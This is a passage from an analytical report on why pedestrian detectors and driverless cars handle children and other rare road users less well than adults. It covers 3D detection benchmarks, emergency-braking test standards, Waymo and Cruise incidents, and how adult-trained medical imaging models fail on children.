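The pose results also count against a simple version of the scarcity explanation. Straight arms were three times as common as bent elbows in these images, yet the detectors did worse on them. Side views were about as common as back views, but the detectors did much worse on side views. The street images that Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern used for training had 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned people, and a detector trained on them had almost the same AP for both groups under the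 50% rule. Evidently a group can be a few times rarer than another without being detected less well. But the King's and Peking images have 33 adults for every child, and nuScenes has about 100. A shortage that large may well have effects that a mild one doesn't.

Adding data in bulk has not settled whether scarce training data explains why detectors miss children. In *Robust Self-Trained Person Detection for Vulnerable Road Users*, Kogure, Watabe and colleagues (2021) pre-trained a detector on 3.5 million images with 9.7 million boxes. The miss rate improved by up to 9.2% for adults, 8.5% for children and 6.5% for elderly people. Children did not gain more than adults, but this doesn't refute the scarcity explanation, because a detector drew the boxes and would have left out any children it missed.

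Scarcity in the training data can harm a group in two ways, because the detector has fewer examples to learn from and the group has less influence on the loss. Wilson and colleagues separate these effects in their skin-tone study. The second can be fixed without new images by giving more weight to errors on that group. When they tripled the weight of darker-skinned people, AP at 75% overlap rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for that group and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people, so the gap narrowed only from 6.3 to 5.1 percentage points.

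On this evidence, children's smaller size probably explains a good part of the gap, but we don't know how much comes from their scarcity in training data. If the problem is too few pixels, a sharper camera would help more than thousands of new pictures of children, which would also raise privacy problems.

### An experiment to separate the two

The easier half of the experiment requires no model training. For each child in the test images, a researcher would select adults with the same height in pixels, in similar light and equally visible, and compare the miss rates. An adult 34 metres away is about as tall in the image as a 1.2-metre child at 24 metres. If the detector missed both equally often, size would be enough to explain the gap, but if it still missed the child more often, something else about children would be involved, such as posture, proportions or scarcity in the training data.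 A researcher would need roughly 600 children, each with many matched adults, to detect a remaining gap of 5 percentage points at a miss rate of about 25%. The King's and Peking team has published labels for 591 children.

The other half involves training the same detector on three sets of equal size. The first set would have the usual mix of people. The second would replace some of those people with distant adults, and the third would use children of the same pixel heights in place of the distant adults. The researcher would test all three detectors on the same children and repeat each training run a few times to allow for chance.

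| What limits the detector | Effect of training on more small adults | Effect of training on more children |
|---|---|---|
| Too few pixels on each child | Little or none | Little or none |
| Too few small figures in training | Fewer children missed | About the same improvement |
| Too few children in training | Little or none | Fewer children missed |

The causes may well be mixed, in which case adding pictures of children and adding pictures of distant adults would both help, but pictures of children would help more. The result in the second row would be convenient, because pictures of distant adults are plentiful and don't require parental consent.

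Even if size explained the whole gap, the gap could still cause harm. Matching children and adults by their size in pixels compares a child with an adult who is ten metres further away, but a car has to stop for the child at her actual distance.

### Why a missed image is not a collision

All these miss rates come from single images, but a moving car's camera takes many. A pedestrian also grows larger in the image as the car approaches, so a miss at 60 metres matters little if the detector finds her at 50. A miss is dangerous if it lasts until the car is too close to stop.

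A rough calculation suggests that whether a size effect leads to a crash depends on how fast the car drives where children might be. Suppose a detector reliably finds people once they are 80 pixels tall. With the camera that Feifel and colleagues used, a 1.7-metre adult reaches that height at about 52 metres and a 1.2-metre child at about 37. Feifel and colleagues allowed 22 metres for stopping at 30 km/h, so the car would stop in time for both. At 50 km/h, the stopping distance grows to about 46 metres, because braking distance rises with the square of speed. The car would then stop in time for the adult but detect the child about nine metres too late.

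The team behind the 2023 study was more willing to apply its results to real cars. Team member Jie Zhang told King's College London that manufacturers don't release details of their software but usually build on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure that they are running into the same issues". The Cruise documents described earlier suggest that at least one company had trouble detecting children. But a company can train on its own recordings, track people from one image to the next and combine several sensors, so its gap between adults and children could be very different in size. Brandão points out that most self-driving cars carry lidar, which none of these tests included.

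## 3D detection when every labelled class is scored

Lidar-based detectors draw a box around most pedestrians, but they rarely recognise which of them are children. The standard nuScenes benchmark hides this by merging children with adults. In *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022) therefore retrained several detectors on 18 nuScenes classes instead of the usual ten, and reported results for common and rare classes separately. They called the task long-tailed 3D detection, after the "long tail" of rare classes.

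The five common classes, which include cars and adults, have more than 50,000 boxes each. The six rare classes are children, strollers, police officers, personal mobility devices, emergency vehicles and debris, with fewer than 5,000 boxes each. The other seven classes fall in between. Wheelchairs aren't among the 18 classes, so even this benchmark has no separate score for them.

Ma and colleagues, who include the whole 2022 team, extended the comparison in a 2026 revision of their paper. The table gives some of their results as mAP, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their method, MMLF, combines the final outputs of a lidar detector and a camera detector.

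| Detector | Sensors | Common classes | Medium | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (modified) | Lidar | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 |
| CMT | Lidar and cameras | 79.9 | 53.0 | 4.8 |
| CCF | Lidar and cameras | 79.8 | 56.2 | 9.2 |
| BEVFusion | Lidar and cameras | 75.5 | 52.0 | 12.8 |
| MMLF | Lidar and cameras | 80.7 | 64.0 | 29.2 |

CCF scores within a point of MMLF on common classes but 20 points lower on rare ones. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed CCF to work in rain and darkness, though, not to detect rare classes.

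The scores for people and the things they push or ride vary even more. The box counts are those given earlier for nuScenes.

| Class | Boxes | Original CenterPoint | CMT | MMLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | 81.2 | 87.7 | 89.2 |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | 14.2 | 34.4 | 63.9 |
| Child | 2,066 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 32.1 |
| Stroller | 1,072 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 45.4 |
| Police officer | 727 | 1.3 | 7.3 | 16.1 |
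| Personal mobility device | 395 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 42.3 |

The scores in the last column depend on more than scarcity. Rare classes seem to score lowest when they resemble a common one. MMLF's two lowest scores in the table are for children and police officers, who look much like ordinary adults. It does better on strollers and personal mobility devices, even though strollers have half as many boxes as children and personal mobility devices a fifth as many.

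The original CenterPoint may have found some children despite its AP of 0.1. The scoring rule in *nuScenes* discards every point on the precision-recall curve at which precision or recall is below 10%, and sets AP to zero if no points remain. If a detector finds half the children but also labels 20 other things as children for each child it finds, its precision is 1 in 21, or just under 5%, so its AP is zero.

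The child scores also depend on few children. They come from the nuScenes validation split, which has 150 scenes and 6,019 labelled moments according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026). If children are spread evenly over the dataset, that split has 300 to 400 child boxes, which could all come from ten children. Ma and colleagues report that repeating the training changes their scores by less than 1%, but this doesn't measure how the scores would change with different children.

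### Three labels for one child

CenterPoint, the lidar detector that MMLF builds on, divides the ground around the car into a grid. For each class it produces a heat map, which estimates how likely each cell is to contain the centre of an object of that class. The original version has several output stages, each for classes of similar size and shape, and the stage for children also handles adults and traffic cones. Peri and colleagues replaced these with a single shared stage. This raised mAP over all 18 classes from 31.2 to 39.2, but the child score stayed at 0.1.

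Peri and colleagues also changed how the detector removes duplicate boxes. In the standard setup, the detector can delete a box that overlaps a more confident one, even if the two have different classes. Rare classes tend to get lower confidence, so it could delete a "child" box and keep an "adult" box on the same person. Their version deletes duplicates only within a class, so both boxes can remain, and the software that plans the car's path has to choose between them.

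Their main change to training is a hierarchical loss, which gives each object three labels instead of one. A child counts as "child", "pedestrian" and "object". The detector now produces 22 heat maps: one for each of the 18 classes, three for broader groups and one for "object". The loss is:

loss = classification error summed over the 22 heat maps + 0.25 × error in the boxes

The detector scores each heat map independently, so a high score for "pedestrian" doesn't lower the score for "child", as it would if all the scores had to add up to one. The hope is that the shared part of the network learns from 200,000 adult boxes what people look like in a lidar scan, and that the "child" output can use what it has learned.

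CenterPoint's rare-class score rose only slightly, from 3.5 to 4.3, mostly because stroller detection improved. The child score again stayed at 0.1. In PointPillars, another lidar detector, the rare-class score fell from 3.4 to 2.9.

At test time the researchers discard the "pedestrian" and "object" outputs because the benchmark scores only the 18 classes. These outputs would be worth keeping in a car, since a confident "pedestrian" detection is reason enough to brake, whether or not the detector can tell a child from an adult.

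### Late fusion, step by step

Lidar measures where something is, but often returns too few points to show what it is. Ma and colleagues note that even people struggle to find strollers in lidar scans. A camera has the opposite weakness, since an image shows what an object is but not directly how far away it is. In 2022 the team tried deleting every lidar box that had no 3D camera detection nearby, which raised the child score from 0.1 to 5.3. MMLF goes further:

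1. A lidar detector (CenterPoint) proposes 3D boxes. Separately, a camera detector (Co-DINO) draws flat boxes on the images. Every box has a class and a confidence score.
2. The program projects the 3D boxes onto the image and pairs them with camera boxes that overlap them enough, as measured by IoU.
3. It discards camera boxes that have no partner. It keeps lidar boxes that have no partner, but lowers their confidence, using a weight of 0.4.
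4. If two paired boxes have different classes, it keeps the position from the lidar box and takes the class and score from the camera box. This step can turn an "adult" into a "child".
5. If the classes agree, it calibrates the two scores and combines them.

Calibration makes the scores comparable, since lidar detectors tend to be under-confident. For each class, the program divides a detector's raw score by a constant and then converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. It combines the calibrated scores with this formula:

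combined score for "child" ∝ camera score × lidar score ÷ prior for "child"

The prior is the probability that an object is a child before anyone looks at the sensor data. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the two sensors' readings are independent given the true class. Each score already reflects how rare children are, so their product counts that rarity twice, and dividing by the prior corrects for this.

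Suppose 1% of candidate objects are children, the camera detector gives "child" a score of 0.5, and the lidar detector gives it 0.1. The lidar score is low but still ten times the prior. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.1 ÷ 0.01 = 5 for "child" and 0.5 × 0.9 ÷ 0.99 = 0.45 for "not child", so the combined probability of a child is 5 ÷ 5.45, or about 92%, compared with 10% without dividing by the priors.

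In practice, Ma and colleagues choose the prior and the calibration constant for each class to maximise its AP on validation images, rather than using the true frequency as the prior. They report results on the nuScenes validation split. If these are the same images, the reported scores are somewhat too high, especially for classes with few examples.

### What holds the rare classes back

Ma and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time.

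| Version | Common classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint with a single output stage | 76.4 | 3.5 |
| + hierarchical loss | 77.1 | 4.3 |
| + late fusion with Co-DINO | 78.8 | 16.9 |
| + external training data for Co-DINO | 79.8 | 23.5 |
| + score calibration | 80.2 | 27.1 |
| + combining scores by the formula | 80.7 | 29.2 |
| Same method with perfect 2D boxes | 85.9 | 73.6 |

The external data, which include the nuImages photographs, added 6.6 points for rare classes and 1.0 for common ones. This is some evidence that scarce data limit performance on rare classes, though the extra pictures contained more examples of every class and the common classes had less room to improve. Results from Argoverse 2 are consistent with this. Its rare classes have more examples, and CenterPoint scored 30.2 on them, compared with 3.5 on the rare classes in nuScenes. But the two datasets have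 different classes, and Argoverse 2 has no "child" label.

In the last row, the correct boxes and classes replace Co-DINO's output, and the rare-class score rises to 73.6, not far below the score for common classes. The lidar boxes are unchanged, so most rare objects must already have one in roughly the right place, and the bottleneck is finding and naming them in the image. No real detector is likely to reach 73.6, because the correct boxes also identify objects that are too hidden for a camera detector to recognise. Still, switching from YOLOv7 to Co-DINO, a better camera detector, raised the child score from 16.7 to 32.1, while the adult score rose by only three points.

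MMLF only relabels and rescores the 3D boxes that the lidar detector proposes, so the rise in child AP from 0.1 to 32.1 doesn't come from locating children whom the lidar detector had missed. Fusion slightly lowers recall among objects less than 40% visible, from 84.1% with CenterPoint to 83.2% with MMLF.

Step 3 is worrying because it discards the camera's detection of a child whom lidar misses. Discarding unpaired camera boxes improves AP, since many are false alarms. But Ma and colleagues show examples in which Co-DINO detected cars that were mostly hidden and MMLF dropped them because lidar had not detected them. MMLF could drop a child emerging from behind an SUV for the same reason.

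MMLF also does worse at a distance, especially on children. Its child AP falls from 37.0 within 30 metres to 1.5 beyond, while its adult AP falls only from 90.2 to 63.9. Ma and colleagues suggest that children are hard to tell from adults because a small child close to the camera looks like a tall adult far away. Lidar could in principle tell them apart, because it measures distance, which allows an estimate of height. But a distant child returns few points, and when the camera and lidar detectors disagree, MMLF uses the camera's class.

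MMLF is also slow. With both detectors running in parallel, it took 360 milliseconds per scan on the researchers' hardware, and a car at 50 km/h travels five metres in that time. The researchers acknowledge that it needs more engineering before it could run in real time.

### Borrowing from models trained on web data

Two other teams use foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) takes detections from OWLv2, which learned from more than ten billion image-text pairs and can search a picture for anything a user names. A second model estimates the distance of every pixel, so FOMO-3D can turn OWLv2's flat boxes into 3D ones. Unlike MMLF, it can therefore propose a box for a child whom the lidar detector missed. A final stage refines all the proposals using both sensors.

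FOMO-3D scored 27.6 on rare classes, 29.8 on children and 90.7 on adults. Yang and colleagues report a large lead over MMLF, but they compared FOMO-3D with an earlier version of MMLF that scored 20.0 on rare classes and 8.8 on children. The 2026 version of MMLF scores slightly higher than FOMO-3D on both.

Most of FOMO-3D's advantage on rare classes disappeared when Yang and colleagues replaced OWLv2 with DETR, a detector they trained on nuImages. The rare-class score fell to 12.2, while the common-class score hardly changed. They attribute the advantage to OWLv2's broad knowledge. But DETR is also an older design, and MMLF with Co-DINO scores about as well as FOMO-3D with OWLv2, so web-scale training may not be the only way to reach that score.

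FOMO-3D doesn't run in real time either. Its creators recommend it for labelling recorded data, where speed matters less.

*SemLT3D* (Vo, Vo and colleagues, 2026) uses a foundation model mainly during training, and its detector needs only cameras. It crops each labelled object out of the image and uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to measure how similar the crop is to each class name. The detector then learns to reproduce these similarities. It can therefore learn from a picture of a child both the correct label and how much she resembles an adult or a police officer. *SemLT3D* also splits part of the network into "experts" and uses the class names to send similar objects to the same expert.

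The rare-class score rose from 3.2 to 6.0, but the common-class score fell from 53.3 to 50.9. Learning from CLIP's similarities alone raised the rare-class score to 5.8, which is most of the gain. Adding experts without guidance from class names cut the rare-class score to 0.3. With a much larger image network, SemLT3D scored 20.8 on rare classes, compared with 12.8 for BEVFusion, even though BEVFusion also uses lidar. Vo and colleagues list no baseline with the same larger network, so it is unclear how much of that score comes from their method.

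### What a child AP of 32 leaves out

Under the nuScenes rules, a predicted box can match only an object of its own class. If a detector finds a child but labels her an adult, she counts as a miss for "child", just as if she had not been detected, and the box counts as a false alarm for "adult". MMLF could therefore have a child AP of 32.1 whether it finds nearly every child or misses many of them.

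CenterPoint found 95.5% of all pedestrians, counting those it put in the wrong pedestrian class, but Ma and colleagues don't split this recall figure by age. Children make up about 0.9% of pedestrians and the detector missed 4.5%, so in principle it could have missed every child. Ma and colleagues also don't give a confidence threshold, so the figure may include boxes with too little confidence for a car to act on.

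Peri and colleagues proposed a partial-credit version of AP because they consider mistaking a child for an adult better than missing the child. When scoring "child", it ignores predicted "child" boxes that fall on a related class, such as an adult, instead of counting them as false alarms. A more lenient version ignores predicted boxes that fall on any other labelled object.

| What happens | Standard child AP | Partial-credit child AP |
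|---|---|---|
| Detector finds a child and calls her "child" | Correct | Correct |
| Detector finds a child and calls her "adult" | Miss | Miss |
| Detector doesn't find a child | Miss | Miss |
| Detector calls an adult "child" | False alarm | Ignored |

For the child class, partial credit removes the penalty for calling an adult a child, but the metric was motivated by the opposite mistake, calling a child an adult. Suppose a detector finds all ten children in a test, calls three of them "child" and seven "adult", and also calls three adults "child". Partial credit raises its precision on children from 50% to 100%, but its recall stays at 30%, the same as if it had not detected the other seven children.

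For MMLF, partial credit raises the child score from 32.1 to 44.7, and the more lenient version raises it to 44.9. The increase directly measures how much labelling adults and other pedestrians as children lowers the score. Ma and colleagues take increases like this as a sign that detectors often find rare objects but give them the wrong label. They may well be right, since detectors that mistake one class for another often make the reverse mistake too.

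A better test would use a confidence threshold at which a car would act, and check whether the detector drew a box of any pedestrian class around each labelled child and, separately, whether it classified her as a child. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) reports something similar for broader classes. Alongside mAP, it counts correct detections, misses and false alarms at a confidence threshold of 0.3, to show how a detector behaves at a setting relevant to real use. It also treats recall as more important than precision for vulnerable road users, because missing one is worse than a false alarm. Anyone with the nuScenes labels and a detector's output could run the same test for children without collecting new data. The evaluator would need a strict limit on the distance between a box and the child it is matched to, because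 with a limit of 4 metres, an extra box on a parent could count as a detection of the child beside her.

### When the wrong class still matters

Labelling a child correctly matters mainly before she enters the road, when the label could make the car slow down. But MMLF almost never recognises children beyond 30 metres, and a car at 50 km/h needs about 46 metres to stop under the assumptions used earlier. At that speed, the car would need another cue to slow down in time, such as a school zone on its map.

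Misclassifying a police officer can matter even if the car hits no one, because a car that takes her for an ordinary adult may ignore her signal to stop. MMLF's AP for police officers is 18.7 within 30 metres and zero beyond that. In one of its failures, the lidar detector labelled an officer as an adult and the camera detector labelled the same officer as a construction worker, so the final label was also wrong.

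Peri and colleagues argue that a car needs to recognise strollers, even though an adult is usually pushing them, because a stroller can be unattended. Even an attended stroller usually enters the road before the adult does, so a car that tracks only the adult may misjudge how much room to leave. It is still unknown how often such errors would change what a car does, because neither Peri and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues tested their detectors with planning software.

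## Rare road users in crash tests and on public roads

Detection benchmarks score the boxes a model draws around people, but a child's safety depends on whether the car stops. Track tests measure this directly by driving a car towards a mannequin, so the result depends on the sensors, software and brakes together. The US federal test includes a child mannequin in only one scenario and leaves out most other rare groups. On public roads, the only repeated error around children that a company has explained in detail came from its cars' prediction and planning, not from a failure to detect anyone.

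### One test with a child mannequin

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver hasn't reacted. The US standard for it, FMVSS 127, dates from NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) and will apply to all new cars and light trucks. To pass, a car must warn the driver and then brake without touching the mannequin. The government's online text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, sets out these pedestrian tests:

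| Situation | Mannequin | Mannequin's speed | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses from the right in plain view | Adult | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day and dark |
| Crosses from the left in plain view | Adult | 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Crosses from behind two parked cars | Child | 5 km/h | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Stands in the car's path | Adult | 0 | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Walks along the road ahead of the car | Adult | 5 km/h | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark |

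Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, also sends a child mannequin out from behind parked cars.

The US standard includes no test with a child dummy in the dark. Starting with daylight is reasonable because young children are out less at night, but the detectors in the King's and Peking study missed far more children at night than by day.

The child test is also easier than it looks. The parked cars are at least 2.2 metres sideways from the path of the test car's centre. At 5 km/h, the child takes about 1.6 seconds to cover that distance. A car at 50 km/h travels 22 metres in that time and needs about 11 metres to stop on the dry, high-grip surface that the standard specifies. That leaves roughly 0.8 seconds to detect the child and apply the brakes. If she ran at 8 km/h, as the adult does in one of the other tests, the car would have only 0.2 seconds. Even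 with a perfect detector, it would be hard to stop in time, so the car would have to approach more slowly.

Published results give little information about children in particular. NHTSA wrote in 2024 that many cars from the 2019 and 2020 model years repeatedly avoided the pedestrian mannequin, even at speeds above those in its existing procedures. Streetsblog's *Four Things to Know About the Historic Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2024) cites less favorable results from a test of 2023 models by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in which only 11% of the systems avoided the mannequin in every test condition. Neither result shows how often a car hit the child mannequin.

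Carmakers do not yet have to meet FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the current deadline of 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary. It found it odd that the government was hurrying driverless cars onto the road at the same time, since they also depend on automatic braking. A court challenge to the standard has been on hold since February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

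### Reflective clothing

In the standard IIHS test, the child and adult mannequins both wear black shirts and blue trousers (Carrier Management, 2025). Road workers, one of the groups missing from driving data, dress differently.

In the IIHS paper *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester, each approaching at 40 km/h as an adult-sized mannequin crossed the road. They varied the street lighting and the mannequin's outfit, which was all black in some trials and included a reflective jacket in others. The Subaru avoided nearly every collision. The Honda and the Mazda hit the mannequin in most trials, and reflective clothing did not correct their poor performance and sometimes made it worse.

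IIHS had given the Honda its second-highest rating for avoiding pedestrians at night. A good rating with the test pedestrian in one set of clothes evidently doesn't guarantee good performance when the clothes change. But the study covers only three models at one speed, so it can't show how common the problem is.

It also can't show the cause. The developers may have had few training images of people in reflective clothing at night. Reflective material also reflects headlight glare into the camera, which could hide the outline of a body however many examples the detector had learned from. More data would help with the first problem, but the second might need a different camera or another kind of sensor.

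### Wheelchair users

Both federal mannequins stand or walk. The standard requires a car to brake for "a pedestrian" but doesn't define the word, so a model could pass every test without anyone having checked whether it brakes for a person in a wheelchair, on crutches or behind a stroller.

The best-known evidence on wheelchair users is an anecdote from Jutta Treviranus, who founded the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto. She has described testing driving models with a simulated version of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. By her account, the models hit the simulated friend. After developers trained the models on more examples of wheelchair users, the models hit her again, with greater confidence.

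This account describes a demonstration. It doesn't give a measured error rate or show how a car on the road today would behave. But the mechanism is plausible. Most wheelchair users move in the direction they face, so a model trained on more of them may predict with more confidence that this woman, who moves backward, is about to leave the road when she is entering it. The model could make this prediction error even if it detected both her and the chair. If the mechanism is real, collecting more data on a rare group may not help its unusual members and may even harm them.

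It would not be hard to include wheelchair users in the crossing tests. Testers could seat the adult mannequin in a wheelchair and repeat the tests, with the chair facing forwards in half the runs and backwards in the rest.

### What Cruise knew

According to Cruise documents that Gizmodo described in 2023, the company's cars had difficulty detecting children, a failure of perception, and did not drive more cautiously near them, a separate failure of driving policy. Cruise told The Intercept that it had the lowest tolerance for risk around children, and that no vehicle, with or without a human driver, has zero risk of collision. That reply is compatible with the documents, because a company can give children priority and still have a system that handles them badly.

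California had already suspended Cruise's permits over a separate incident, in which a Cruise car struck and dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path. Maxwell (2026) mentions the incident in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*. Without the underlying test results, outsiders can't tell how large Cruise's gap between children and adults was.

### Waymo and school buses

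In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing, because children may be about to cross. Other US states have similar laws. A car that obeys these laws protects children it hasn't detected, and it only needs to recognise the bus, which is much easier to see than a child.

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for school buses and then driving on too soon. Waymo explained why in a filing with the regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have features that stop them from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to get out of its way.

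So the failure was in prediction and driving policy. Waymo says the sensors that detect pedestrians kept working while its cars passed the buses. The problem resembles the merged classes in nuScenes, because making way is sensible when a public bus is about to pull out but dangerous when a school bus is letting children off.

Waymo's recall covered 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. Local counts were higher. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

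Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025, but they kept passing stopped school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

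In this case, the car's perception system apparently could not resolve the scene with confidence, but the car waited and requested help, and a person gave the wrong answer. Five human drivers passed the same bus, so the car did no worse than the traffic around it, though that is a low standard when children are boarding. Two days later, Austin's schools recorded another incident involving a bus on a special-needs route.

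In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. It said that most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. The rate per mile could still have fallen, because the incidents before the fix come from about two months of driving and those after it may come from a much longer period. The public can't check this because the published filing doesn't give the total, according to the website Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo responded that it has had no citations since March. The causes of the later incidents are unknown, and the inquiry is partly intended to find them.

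### The child in Santa Monica

According to the NTSB's preliminary account of the January 2026 collision with the nine-year-old, the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead, which early reports had described as double-parked. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past a 15 mph zone.

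Those two miles per hour may have mattered. By Waymo's figures, the car had slowed from 17 mph to just under 6 mph at contact. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, and √(17² − 6²) is 15.9, so a car braking equally hard from just under 16 mph would have stopped in the same distance. At 15 mph, braking equally hard from the same point, the Waymo would have stopped just short of the girl.

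If Waymo's account is right, perception didn't fail, but the driving policy is still in question. The car kept to the speed limit, but NHTSA is examining how Waymo's software is meant to behave in and near school zones. Waymo has said the car performed exactly as planned, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), but that would not show that the plan was adequate. The NTSB has yet to determine a probable cause.

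### The toddler in San Francisco

On 28 August 2026, a two-year-old fell in a San Francisco crosswalk just as a Waymo pulled away from a stop sign. Her father told the San Francisco Chronicle that he rushed forward with her stroller to get between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet away. He believed she could easily have been killed. Waymo says the car had stopped before he pushed the stroller in front of it.

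In both accounts, as Maxwell relays them, the car had detected the family. The father saw it display a signal that it was yielding to pedestrians, but he did not wait to see whether it would yield. It is unknown whether anything failed. The car's recordings would show when it began to brake and whether it had correctly predicted that a fallen toddler would stay where she was.

### Waymo's injury record

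Driverless-car companies have good grounds to object when benchmark miss rates are applied to their cars. Waymo's cars combine several sensors and get repeated looks at each pedestrian, and the company also has results from public roads. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo counts seven crashes in which a pedestrian was hurt, and estimates that human drivers would have had 93 over the same distance. For cyclists, it counts nine and estimates 65 for human drivers.

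The comparison is more careful than most. It includes Waymo's crashes regardless of fault. The human figure comes from police reports in the same counties, weighted toward the areas where Waymo drives most and adjusted upward because police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. But the estimate doesn't adjust for time of day, which affects how many children a car meets. A fleet that did much of its driving late in the evening would hurt few children even if it handled them poorly. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) presents two newer studies that account for time and place. But differences of this kind are unlikely to explain a thirteenfold gap in pedestrian injuries, and Waymo's cars very probably hurt fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers.

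Injury counts also leave out incidents that injure no one, such as the school-bus violations in the recall and the close calls with pedestrians and cyclists that a CNN investigation found. Maxwell (2026) summarises that investigation in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*.

Waymo breaks its results down by city, severity and type of crash, but it gives no separate figures for children or disabled people. The total still limits how many of its crashes could have involved children. If children make up a tenth of the pedestrians whom human drivers injure in these cities, human drivers would have injured about nine children over the same distance. Even if all seven of Waymo's crashes involved a child, its record would be slightly better than theirs.

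Waymo could still be protecting children much less well than adults. If four of the seven crashes involved children, Waymo would, on the same assumption, have cut injuries by 57% for children and 96% for adults, a difference not visible in the published figure of 93%. The total is almost no evidence of how well Waymo protects wheelchair users. If they make up 1% of injured pedestrians, human drivers would have hurt about one, and zero for Waymo could easily be luck.

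The missing figure for children would take little work to produce. Waymo publishes a list of its crashes with the matching federal report numbers, so somebody would have to find the ages of the people hurt in seven cases. The number of children injured per mile can then be calculated from Waymo's total mileage and those ages, which police reports normally record. Waymo says it can't compare its cars with particular kinds of driver, such as sober ones, because nobody knows how many miles they drive, but a rate for injured children doesn't require that information.

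## Children in medical images, face analysis and speech recognition

No published driving experiment separates the effect of scarce training data from the effect of children's size, but medical researchers have come closer to doing so. Several teams trained a model on adult scans, tested it on children, then added children's scans to the training data and tested it again. The models trained only on adults often performed very badly on the youngest children, and adding children's scans closed most of the gap.

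### Few children in public scans

*Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Hua, Heller and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 public datasets, of which only 116 gave enough information on patients' ages. In those 116, just under 1% of patients were children. The version published in Nature Health in April 2026 covers 203 datasets, 135 of them with usable age data. According to AuntMinnie's *Children 'almost invisible' in public imaging datasets*, 6,026 of their 512,608 patients were children, or 1.2%.

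*Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (2026), from Cincinnati Children's, the hospital that led the study, compares children's share of public datasets with their 22% share of the US population. But children need fewer scans than adults and account for about 4% of US imaging examinations, so a fairer estimate is that public datasets have under a third of the children they should.

The review also counted only data that anyone can download without permission. In a revised version, Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) explain that stricter access rules for children's data excluded most of the childhood cancer sets in one large archive. Hospitals and companies may therefore hold far more children's scans than the review found. But academic researchers mostly use public data. Of 46 papers from a specialist conference, 37 used public data and one was about children.

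The shortage of children's images varies by type of scan. There are about six adult images for each child's image in ultrasound, and 317 in CT. Lu, Hua and Erdman found five children's images among almost 19,000 MRI images suitable for training models to diagnose disease. One dataset supplied 70% of the children's X-rays in the earlier versions of the review, but it was made for estimating bone age, so it is little use for training a model to read chest X-rays.

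Developers also lose age information when they combine datasets. Eight of the reviewed datasets reused images from collections that had recorded patients' ages, but all eight dropped the ages, so nobody can use these datasets to calculate a separate error rate for children.

### Healthy children who look ill

The right answer for the same medical image can depend on the patient's age, whereas a pedestrian detector should label both children and adults "pedestrian".

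Radiologists judge whether a heart is enlarged partly by dividing its width on a chest X-ray by the width of the chest. Shin, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, give the normal range as below 50% for adults and below 60% for newborns, so a ratio of 55% is a warning sign in an adult but normal in a newborn. A model trained only on adults can learn the adult threshold perfectly and still misjudge newborns, and more adult X-rays would not correct this.

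Shin and colleagues show two such errors by a commercial product, Lunit INSIGHT. It flagged an enlarged heart in a three-month-old boy whose heart-to-chest width ratio of 50% was normal for his age. In a four-month-old girl, it mistook the thymus, a gland that is large in infancy and later shrinks, for diseased lung. Children's growing vertebrae cause similar trouble because they can be naturally wedge-shaped, like an adult's compression fracture.

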